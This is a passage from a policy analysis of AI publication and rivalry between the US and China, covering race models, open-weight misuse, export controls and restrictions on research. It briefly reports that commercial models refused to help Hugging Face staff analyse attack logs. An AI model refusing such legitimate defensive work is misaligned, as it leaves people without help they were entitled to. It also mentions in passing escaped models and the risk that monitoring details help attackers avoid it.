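Public evidence can also weaken the influence of people who profit from fear of a rival. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for an AI race comes from the American technology industry. In earlier rivalries, groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. When the evidence is public, critics can check such claims. But lobbyists can cite a strong Chinese test result as a reason to drop safety rules.

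Accurate information about a rival can also cause alarm. Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was at least level with the United States in space technology, and President Eisenhower then gave the delayed American satellite project a higher priority. President Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Part of that reaction came from misreading the training cost, but R1 was in fact close to the best American models.

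*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a worse possibility, that a government might attack its rival's data centres if it saw the rival about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. It would have a reason to strike first if superintelligence would let its owner overpower any other country's armed forces. Katzke and Futerman do not think secrecy would prevent this, because a project of that size would be visible from its construction, energy use and supply chains.

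One argument is that two informed governments would both prefer to hold back if each trusted the other to do so. In an example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* points from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. It should therefore hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine.

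With those payoffs, even weak evidence of restraint would be enough. But publications, which show what a company has built, are poor evidence of restraint because they cannot rule out a secret project. Governments would need inspections or other checks to do that. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance would also expose military secrets. Ordinary publication largely avoids this problem because the publisher decides what to release, but that also makes it weaker evidence.

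### Whether a less frightened side is more careful

Competition within each country limits how much safer the race can become when each side is reassured about the other's progress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete with one another if all three were certain that China was a year behind. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would also keep competing with one another if they were reassured about the United States.

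A leader may also use its lead for something other than safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and use part of it to improve safety if necessary. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe.

A visible pause may encourage the side that is behind to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both race when they are nearly level and value victory more than they fear catastrophe, and both pause when they fear catastrophe enough. Under some conditions between these cases, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.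 Knowing the size of the gap would not remove that temptation, though a greater fear of catastrophe would.

### Whether safety methods spread

The evidence for this premise is better. DeepSeek's risk policy refers to a published Chinese framework, and Chinese writers have drawn lessons from American incident reports. Rendall and colleagues favour joint safety research because whoever builds superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it.

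But a laboratory can read about a safety method and still not use it. Laboratories in a close race are least likely to use methods that slow development or weaken the product. Some safety methods also make models more useful, which speeds up the race. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI from people's judgements of its behaviour, partly as safety research. OpenAI later used this approach to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

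### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, attack the argument at a deeper level. In their mathematical model, information about rivals is perfectly accurate and can still make disaster more likely. The model has these rules:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
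- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. Precautions therefore cost speed.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e*, called enmity, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When *μ* is high, differences in capability matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. For two teams, the equilibrium safety levels are as follows, with any result above 1 counted as 1:

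nobody knows any capability: *s* = *μ* / 2*e*

each team knows only its own: *s* = *c* / (1 + *e*)

both teams know both: the leader's *s* = (leader's *c* − laggard's *c*) / *e*

In the first case, cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team wins half the time anyway, and then the cut only adds risk. The formula gives the safety level at which the gain equals the loss.

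In the second case, a team with a high capability knows that it will probably win, so it can afford precautions.

In the third case, the leader has to worry about one particular rival. The leader lowers its own safety until that rival could overtake it only by taking risks so large that the rival would be no worse off losing.

Suppose enmity is 1, *μ* is 2, and the two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety level of 1.2 / 2 = 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If each knows both capabilities, the leader's safety level falls to 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent.

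Suppose the laggard's capability is only 0.3. A leader that knows this chooses a safety level of 0.9, and the risk falls to 10 percent. Without that knowledge, the leader would still choose 0.6. At this level of enmity, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer if the laggard has less than half the leader's capability, and more dangerous if more than half.

Averaging over all possible pairs of capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster:

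| Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but AI companies cannot choose it because they constantly test their own models. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns. When enmity is 0.5, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer on average if *μ* is below about 1.67, and more dangerous if *μ* is above that.

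When *μ* is high, knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous. If teams know only their own capability, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which means both teams must be weak. If they also know their rival's, the winner takes large risks whenever the two are close in capability, even if both are strong. As *μ* rises, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close.

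Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and otherwise keep it to themselves. They add that secrecy can damage the trust an agreement would need.

This result depends on how bad a disaster is compared with losing. When enmity is 1, a disaster is no worse than a rival's success, so a team about to lose has no reason to avoid gambling. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a disaster can be far worse than even a bitter enemy's victory, so both states may prefer to pause.

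### When luck matters

In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the other rules but add luck. If the two scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(*m* *k*₁) / (e^(*m* *k*₁) + e^(*m* *k*₂))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.3 higher wins 57 percent of the time if *m* is 1, and 95 percent of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the earlier one.

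Luck makes cutting corners less attractive because a small gain in speed no longer guarantees victory. This matters most to states that know they are nearly level, since they are the most tempted to cut corners. As decisiveness falls, they become careful faster than states that know only their own capability. In one example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44, the race is safer if both states know both capabilities when *m* is below about 6, and safer if each knows only its own when *m* is higher.

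Together, the two models show that information about a rival makes a race safer if the two sides turn out to be far apart, or if luck plays a large part in who wins. It makes a race more dangerous if the sides are close and hostile and a small lead nearly decides the result.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both sides then take even less care, because each controls only part of the risk. This version probably fits AI better than the basic one, since an escaped or misused model can do harm whether or not its developer is leading.

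The paper illustrates its results with historical cases. The missile race was dangerous because the United States wrongly believed it was far behind, and the space race was dangerous because both sides could see that they were close. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases help explain the model but don't test it. South Africa is the example of a small gap, even though it was far behind both superpowers.

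It is hard to tell which conditions apply to AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology develops an existing one and the participants expect rapid progress. That describes AI in late 2026 quite well, which is a reason to doubt that visibility makes the race safer. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of American ones with far less computing power, so an advantage in resources seems less decisive than it could be. Nobody has measured decisiveness or enmity for AI. Both models also assume that the two sides know the same amount about each other, which isn't true of the United States and China.

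### Openness about safety, goals and capabilities

"Openness" covers several practices with different effects, which Bostrom treats separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He considers openness about safety measures and an organisation's goals plausibly good for both present and future people. But he argues that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors just as very advanced AI arrives. The leader might then lose the race if it used any safety method that caused a delay.

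By this standard, Anthropic's risk reports and DeepSeek's risk policy are more clearly beneficial than papers on training methods. Bostrom is less sure about openness about capabilities, and the two race models show why, since the effect depends on how close the rivals are. He also argues that openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the gains from AI to itself, a benefit those models leave out.

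Many publications mix these categories. A system card, for example, covers both safety and capabilities. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials learned about the model's abilities, and every other laboratory gained access to its design.

### Ufimtsev's equations

The best-known example of a publication that taught a rival is a Soviet book, *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, about how radio waves bend and scatter when they meet an edge. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a radio engineering institute in Moscow, published it there in 1962.

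Radar detects an aircraft by the radio waves it reflects. The usual way to calculate the reflection treated each surface as part of an endless flat sheet, so it was wrong near the edges. Ufimtsev worked out a correction for edges, and the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division translated his book in 1971.

In 1975 Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at the American aircraft company Lockheed, was working on an aircraft that would be hard for radar to detect. Its flat panels would reflect most of the waves away from the radar, so much of the signal that still returned would come from the edges. Overholser used Ufimtsev's equations in a computer program that predicted how visible a shape would be to radar, which let Lockheed compare designs without building each one. Its test aircraft flew in 1977 and the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, in 1981. Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed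 division that developed them, later called Ufimtsev's book the Rosetta Stone of stealth.

Rich's story may overstate the book's role, since Lockheed's engineers still had to think of the flat panels and make a very unstable aircraft fly, but the book clearly helped them. American intelligence learned almost nothing from it about Soviet military plans, so publishing it only hurt the Soviet Union. Soviet censors held back work with an obvious military use, and this theory did not seem to have one. A publisher who tries to withhold only dangerous results has to guess how others will use each result more than ten years later.

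### What publication teaches a rival in AI

AI methods spread quickly between the United States and China. DeepSeek trained V4 with an American method published in 2024. American labs have adopted Chinese methods too. In February 2024, DeepSeek published GRPO, a less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning that scores each of a model's answers against its other answers to the same question. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, was using it about a year later.

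Both race models treat each team's capability as fixed, so publication only reveals it. In reality, a published method can also raise the laggard's capability and narrow the gap. In the 2013 model, with an enmity of 1 and both capabilities known, the risk of disaster is 40 percent if the leader is ahead by 0.6. If published methods halve that lead, the risk rises to 70 percent.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), another model of technology races, supports the same conclusion. In the model, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, adopts a risky technology only if it first catches up, so teaching it how to catch up could create the danger.

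*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that a leader can sometimes prevent a race by sharing other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. This resembles the bargain in which states gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear power. When a laboratory publishes its methods, it gives away something its government might have offered in such a bargain.

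Publishing a method helps rivals only to a limited extent. A method is of little use to a laboratory without the chips to apply it, and Chinese developers say they lack computing power. Competing laboratories would also find many methods on their own. OpenAI never published how it trained o1, but DeepSeek had a similar model within four months.

### Misuse of open weights

Downloadable weights help anyone who can run a model, including criminals, whereas papers mostly help people who can build one. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) examines whom a developer holds back by keeping a model private. The analysis considers three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as states and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and defenders such as hospitals and software maintainers.

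Adversaries and defenders who cannot download the model may obtain a substitute, for instance by theft, distillation or using another company's release. Commey assumes that a group obtains one at a constant rate, *λ* per year. The extra capability that the group can expect to have after *t* years because of an open release is then

*q* × e^(−*λt*)

where *q* is how useful the model is to the group. The second part of the formula is the chance that the group would still have no substitute.

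In Commey's main example, *λ*, the yearly rate at which a group obtains a substitute for the model, is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. Adversaries therefore need about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute, and defenders about 1.43 years. After one year, 39 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders would be expected to still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, an open release therefore adds more to the defenders' abilities. But opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so they gain nearly its full value.

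Commey compares four policies: hosted access only, early access for selected defenders followed by open release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Sophisticated users can remove the safeguards, but the safeguards may still stop casual users. He tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy was best in some of them.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
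|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for defenders, then open release | 31.3% |
| Hosted access only | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey chose the range of each assumption to illustrate the argument, so these shares are not probabilities. Hosted access was best in 32.3 percent of the combinations when he widened the ranges and in 7.7 percent when he narrowed them. With the original ranges, its share rose from 2.5 percent in the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. How much misuse a release causes is therefore one of the most important things to know, but nobody has measured it.

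The break-in at Hugging Face provides some evidence that open-weight models help defenders. When its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, commercial models refused because the material looked like an attack. The staff finished the work with a copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Open-weight models also help attackers, at low cost. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with two versions of Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices. The largest models are harder to run privately. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3.

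Commey's argument also shows that the added risk from Chinese releases falls on the victims of criminals in every country, including China. The US government learns a lot about a Chinese model by downloading it, but gains little capability because it already has access to stronger ones. An American company that released the weights of its best closed model would give Chinese laboratories far more capability, because they have nothing equal to it.

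### Informing without teaching

A publisher that wanted to inform a rival while helping it as little as possible would release results rather than methods or models.

| Publication | What a rival learns | What help it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from outside testers | How capable the model is | Very little |
| Incident reports and safety tests | Which precautions failed | Mostly help with safety |
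| Loss records and solved problems | How fast the developer is improving | Proof that the result is possible |
| Technical reports | The design, and sometimes the computing used | Methods it can copy |
| Open weights | Almost anything about the model's behaviour | The model itself |

Incident reports and safety tests are the best things to publish. A rival can learn from them what it most needs to know about another country's laboratories, and the publisher should want the rival to have the help they provide. Some details of monitoring are an exception, because they could help an attacker avoid it.

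Scores from outside testers give away even less and can provide some of the information a rival would get from weights, but only if the rival trusts the testers. A Chinese official has little reason to accept an American agency's account of an American model, and the same is true in reverse. Weights are strong evidence because a rival can run its own tests on them, but releasing them also gives the rival the model.

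Authors disagree most about scores. Armstrong and colleagues would keep capabilities secret when rivals are hostile and skill matters more than risk-taking. Emery-Xu and colleagues would usually prefer both sides to know, unless a small lead nearly decides the race. Katzke and Futerman think a race would endanger even the winner, so they expect informed governments to hold back. An American official who thinks being six months behind China would be as bad as a catastrophe has reason to fear an accurate score that shows the two countries level, though an official who thinks a catastrophe would be far worse has much less reason.

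## How laws and company policies are narrowing publication

A government or company may restrict publication to avoid helping a hostile country, to protect a commercial advantage, or to stop criminals and others from misusing the work. A rival that notices a missing paper or model should draw a different conclusion in each case.

Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed to earn more from its API. That decision revealed little about Chinese policy, and Alibaba can reverse it if the market changes. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected security teams, but it announced the model and explained the limit, so Chinese readers learned that Anthropic thought the model was dangerous, which implied that it was strong. By contrast, a closure directed at a hostile state can apply to every company at once and may last as long as the hostility. The Politburo ordered such a closure in 1947, when it decided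 to stop foreign-language editions of Soviet journals.

The reasons often overlap, and officials may give only the most respectable one. The main reasons in the table are therefore judgements rather than official explanations.

| Measure | Main reason | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| China's limits on foreign access to the academic database CNKI, 2023 | Hostility between states | Control of data in general |
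| US rule on the weights of closed models, 2025 (rescinded) | Hostility between states | Fear of misuse |
| US proposals to ban Chinese open models, 2025–2026 | Hostility between states | Commercial advantage |
| China's draft export controls on AI, October 2026 | No single reason | All three |
| Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | Commercial advantage | – |
| DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights, December 2026 | Fear of misuse | – |
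| OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on cryptography findings, December 2026 | Fear of misuse | Hostility between states |

### Beijing's debate over open weights

Chinese scholars and officials were discussing limits on open weights months before the government proposed any. In May 2026 the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on the subject, where, according to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control. Developers of ordinary open-source technology would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and fall under export controls. Developers would normally withhold technology central to national security or release it only within strict limits.

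Another legal scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may release. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone make parts of a chemical or biological weapon, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the second condition would ban the release of most strong coding models, because finding faults in software is part of what they do.

Reuters reported on 7 July that China's Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at the meetings also suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law. Later that month, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, leaders of Chinese laboratories said the government had not pressed them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Both accounts may be true,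 since the ministry could have discussed possible limits without pressing companies to close their models.

President Xi Jinping told the same conference that countries should encourage open source, but also that AI must remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it evidently found their risks acceptable.

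Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change this. The best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone who used one to reach a large Chinese audience would still have to get past identity checks and surveillance. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets are more likely than dissidents to prompt a change. In Shen (2026), *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, technology policy scholar Mark Witzke similarly said that China might decide, as the United States had with Mythos, that some models are too dangerous to release.

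Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 about two weeks after Webster's article appeared, even though the model had become much better at writing attack code. The government allowed that release too, so it would probably intervene only at a higher level of hacking ability than GLM-5.3's.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, in *Announcement No. 48* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of them concern AI, and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern biopharmaceuticals and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

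The ministries' draft excludes AI technology that has already become public through open-sourcing, academic papers or similar means, so it does not affect weights that people have already downloaded or methods that companies have described.

The rules treat new open releases differently. Companies that open-source a restricted AI technology will get an automatic licence, usually as soon as they apply, a Commerce Ministry spokesman said on the day of the announcement. The announcement's main text does not say how companies would license these releases. Customers abroad can keep using restricted models through an API, a website or an app, because the technology stays in China, but installing such a model on servers abroad counts as an export.

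Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), reports that the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model uses at least 10²⁶ FLOP of computing, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten best in ability. Rong also worked out how the draft would apply to some well-known models.

| Model | Condition met | Weights public? | Effect of the draft |
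|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Parameters | Yes | None on the published version |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Parameters | Yes | None on the published version |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Top-ten ability | Yes | None on the published version |
| Ernie 5.0 (Baidu) | Parameters | No | Restricted |

The computing limit would catch few Chinese models at present. V4 Pro's pretraining used only about a tenth of that amount.

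Other rules in the draft apply to models of any size, depending on their training data or use. Companies could not export a model trained on "core data", the legal category in China for data most important to national security, and would need a licence to export one trained on less sensitive "important data". The draft would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find security flaws. A general model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 might conceivably fall under these last two rules even if it were well below the size limit.

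Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any listed technology. This applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or come under foreign control. They must state the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. These requirements suit a sale better than an upload to a public website, which has no single recipient. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

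On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* ("What is China's 'AI ban' about?") that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) that neither company immediately commented. The headline's "cleared" may be too strong, because the announcement requires companies to register but mentions no approval. The post was probably meant to reassure foreign users, who had been asking whether China was cutting off access to its models.

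In November, while the temporary rules were in force, Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the world's largest open model. It must have exceeded the two-trillion limit, since the smaller Kimi K3 already did.

The government's reasons for the revision are mixed. The spokesman said it was not aimed at any country and was meant to keep AI under human control and prevent its improper spread. That fits the ban on malicious code but does not explain the controls on chip design or on solar manufacturing, which China dominates, although the spokesman pointed to military uses of solar technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as part of the competition with Washington.

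Rong traces it partly to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. The requirement to register a change to foreign control would give the ministry early warning of any similar sale.

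The draft has probably narrowed publication very little so far, and it is milder than Chen's proposal, which would require a security assessment before any frontier release. But it would give the ministry notice of new releases and create a licence that the ministry could later make harder to get. The exemption for papers also covers only technology that is already public. Neither the main text nor the spokesman's remarks addressed whether a laboratory would need a licence to publish a new paper on a restricted method. If companies were unsure, their lawyers might tell them to leave details out, and a foreign reader could mistake the omissions for signs of a secret programme.

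On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The Chinese government does not appear to have issued the final catalogue by early December.

### How readers can close a source

China had already closed some open sources to foreign readers. The China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic database, holds an estimated 90 percent or more of China's scholarly publications, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023). In March 2023 China's internet regulator imposed new oversight on parts of the database. From 1 April foreign subscribers could no longer download theses, conference proceedings, patents or statistics, though the main journal database stayed open. American and other libraries complained about the restrictions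 in *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023).

Officially, the suspension followed an audit of whether CNKI complied with Chinese law on sending data abroad, according to the California Digital Library's *Select CNKI resources undergo temporary suspension*. In May the Wall Street Journal gave another explanation, that senior Chinese officials were alarmed by reports in which American think tanks used public Chinese sources to study sensitive subjects, such as cooperation between the armed forces and private organisations, according to Bloomberg's summary, *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says*. The Journal named Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) notes that some of the research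 concerned the Chinese military's use of AI.

The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and Bloomberg's summary says only that the reports were at least part of the cause. Chinese regulators had opened a cybersecurity review of CNKI in June 2022, so they were already worried about its data. In *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid*, CSET confirmed that it was notified of changes to its access in March, but it could not know why. The explanation is plausible because the think tanks had published their findings and listed their sources, so officials could see what foreigners were learning.

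Any analyst who publishes findings from a rival's open sources risks losing those sources, because their owners may close them after seeing how useful they are. The CIA reduced this risk by disguising one of its digests, while CSET and CAISI accept it in return for open criticism.

The risk also depends on who controls the source. One regulator could close parts of CNKI with a single order. Nobody can withdraw Kimi K3's weights, which are already on computers around the world, but Beijing could stop the next release. CAISI's reports may influence that decision. To explain why Beijing has not acted, Webster cites the finding by CAISI and UK AISI that Kimi K3 trailed American models in cyberattacks. A finding that a Chinese model could easily break into Chinese banks might lead Beijing to block releases.

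Closures are not always permanent. By April 2024 foreign subscribers to CNKI could again download theses, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks, according to an updated version of the *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023) from East View, CNKI's American distributor. The map did not list patents among the restored materials. In *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023), CNAS argued that cutting off data made both countries less safe, because governments that know less about each other are more likely to miscalculate. The argument applies equally to AI publications, though CNAS had a stake in access because its own work depended on the data.

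### American law on published research

American export controls do not generally apply to unclassified technology or software that its owner has published. The regulations count something as published if anyone can get it and is free to pass it on, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. A researcher may also send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign journal to have it published. An American company can therefore describe a training method in a paper without an export licence, even though Chinese military engineers may read it. The company might need a licence to send the same method privately to a Chinese laboratory.

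The exclusion is broad partly because of a dispute in the early 1980s. American officials feared that Soviet engineers were using American research to build weapons. In August 1982, shortly before an optics conference in San Diego, the Defense Department objected to some of the papers, and authors withdrew about a hundred. A month later, a National Academy of Sciences panel published *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), known as the Corson report after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson.

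The panel had heard secret evidence from the intelligence agencies. It concluded that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through open scientific communication. Spying, illegal sales and legal purchases of equipment mattered far more. The panel advised the government to leave university research unrestricted unless a technology met all four of these conditions:

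- It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic research and use.
- It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production methods.
- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any other friendly source protects it equally well.

AI clearly meets the condition about speed and often meets the one about military use. But most published AI methods would fail the last condition, because Chinese laboratories publish similar work. If the American government censored a paper on reinforcement learning, for example, a reader in Beijing could still read DeepSeek's paper on the subject.

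President Reagan adopted much of the panel's approach in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government should classify research if national security requires control. Officials therefore have to decide in advance what is secret, rather than pressure authors after the work is done. In 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration confirmed that the directive still applied.

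NSDD-189 was written for universities and laboratories that do federally funded research. It distinguishes fundamental research from industrial development, whose results companies usually keep private. Much of the most important AI research is now industrial. The directive does not protect OpenAI's unpublished methods from government control or give OpenAI a reason to publish them.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control model weights directly through its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure that China later used in its draft. The framework exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because controlling them would have achieved little when anyone could download a better model. A stronger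 open release from China could therefore have exempted some closed American models.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, saying it would have burdened American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Nothing had replaced it by August 2026, according to Cheung and Wang. American companies keep their best weights private mainly for commercial reasons and because they fear misuse, not because export law forbids publication.

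### Conferences and journals

Publishers have sometimes gone further than the law required. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, which limits exports to the companies named on it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society based in New York, then barred Huawei's employees from reviewing or editing papers. IEEE's lawyers feared that sending an unpublished manuscript to a Huawei employee might count as an export. Chinese scientists protested, and some resigned from IEEE's journals. The society dropped the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

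In March 2026, NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, told authors that it could not review or publish work from institutions under American sanctions, and linked to a search tool that covered many Chinese companies and universities. The China Association for Science and Technology said that it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would no longer count NeurIPS papers as achievements. The organisers reversed the policy within the week, explaining that the tool covered far more institutions than the law required them to exclude.

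Both organisations were responding to hostility between the two states, but neither government had asked for the restrictions. Both backed down quickly because they depend on Chinese authors. If the NeurIPS rule had lasted, Chinese companies could still have posted their papers online, but American readers would have lost the reviewers' criticism of that work and the chance to question its authors in person.

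### Proposed American limits on Chinese models

Some American politicians want to limit the use of Chinese models. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China, which could have made downloading a DeepSeek model a crime. That June, members of both parties proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. Cheung and Wang write that by July 2026 the debate in Washington had moved towards banning open-weight models by country of origin, or requiring labels that show where a model comes from.

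Labelling Chinese models would not reduce what Americans can learn, and it might help companies that use one without realising it. A general ban would do more damage. Hugging Face is an American company, so it might have to remove Chinese models, and researchers would need to get them from Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope. CAISI would probably receive an exception, but universities and security companies might not, which would leave fewer people able to check CAISI's results.

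A ban would also weaken Chinese companies' motive to publish. Z.ai opened its models partly to reach American customers who would not use its API. But companies would still want users in other countries, so many releases would probably continue.

Supporters of a ban on downloading Chinese models worry about hidden faults in the models and about dependence on a rival. Commercial advantage also plays a part, because a ban would remove cheap competitors to American developers. A ban would face a legal challenge. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. It is uncertain whether judges would treat model weights like printed material.

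### Cryptography

The most recent restriction concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it.

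In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The NSA has made such requests before. In 1977 one of its employees warned IEEE that publishing papers on cryptography might break export law. Four years later a group of academics and officials recommended that authors send their papers to the NSA before publication and consider any changes it suggested. Compliance was voluntary, and open research on cryptography kept growing. Compliance with the government's 2026 requests was also voluntary.

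There is good reason to delay publishing these findings, because criminals could exploit a weakness before banks and software companies repair it. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it could benefit if a weakness stayed secret and unrepaired. A Chinese official cannot tell whether the agency wants time to fix the weakness or to exploit it. China's systems may rely on the same mathematics, but the companies reported the weaknesses only to the US government.

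The companies' statement also reveals that AI can find weaknesses worth hiding, which gives Chinese cryptographers a reason to look for them with their own models. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but not slow down, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

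## What would be lost if hostility ended publication

If relations worsened, China could make its planned licences for open releases hard to get, and the United States could ban Chinese models or press its own companies to publish less. These measures might stop only some kinds of publication, so the loss would depend on which kinds ended.

### If weights stop but papers continue

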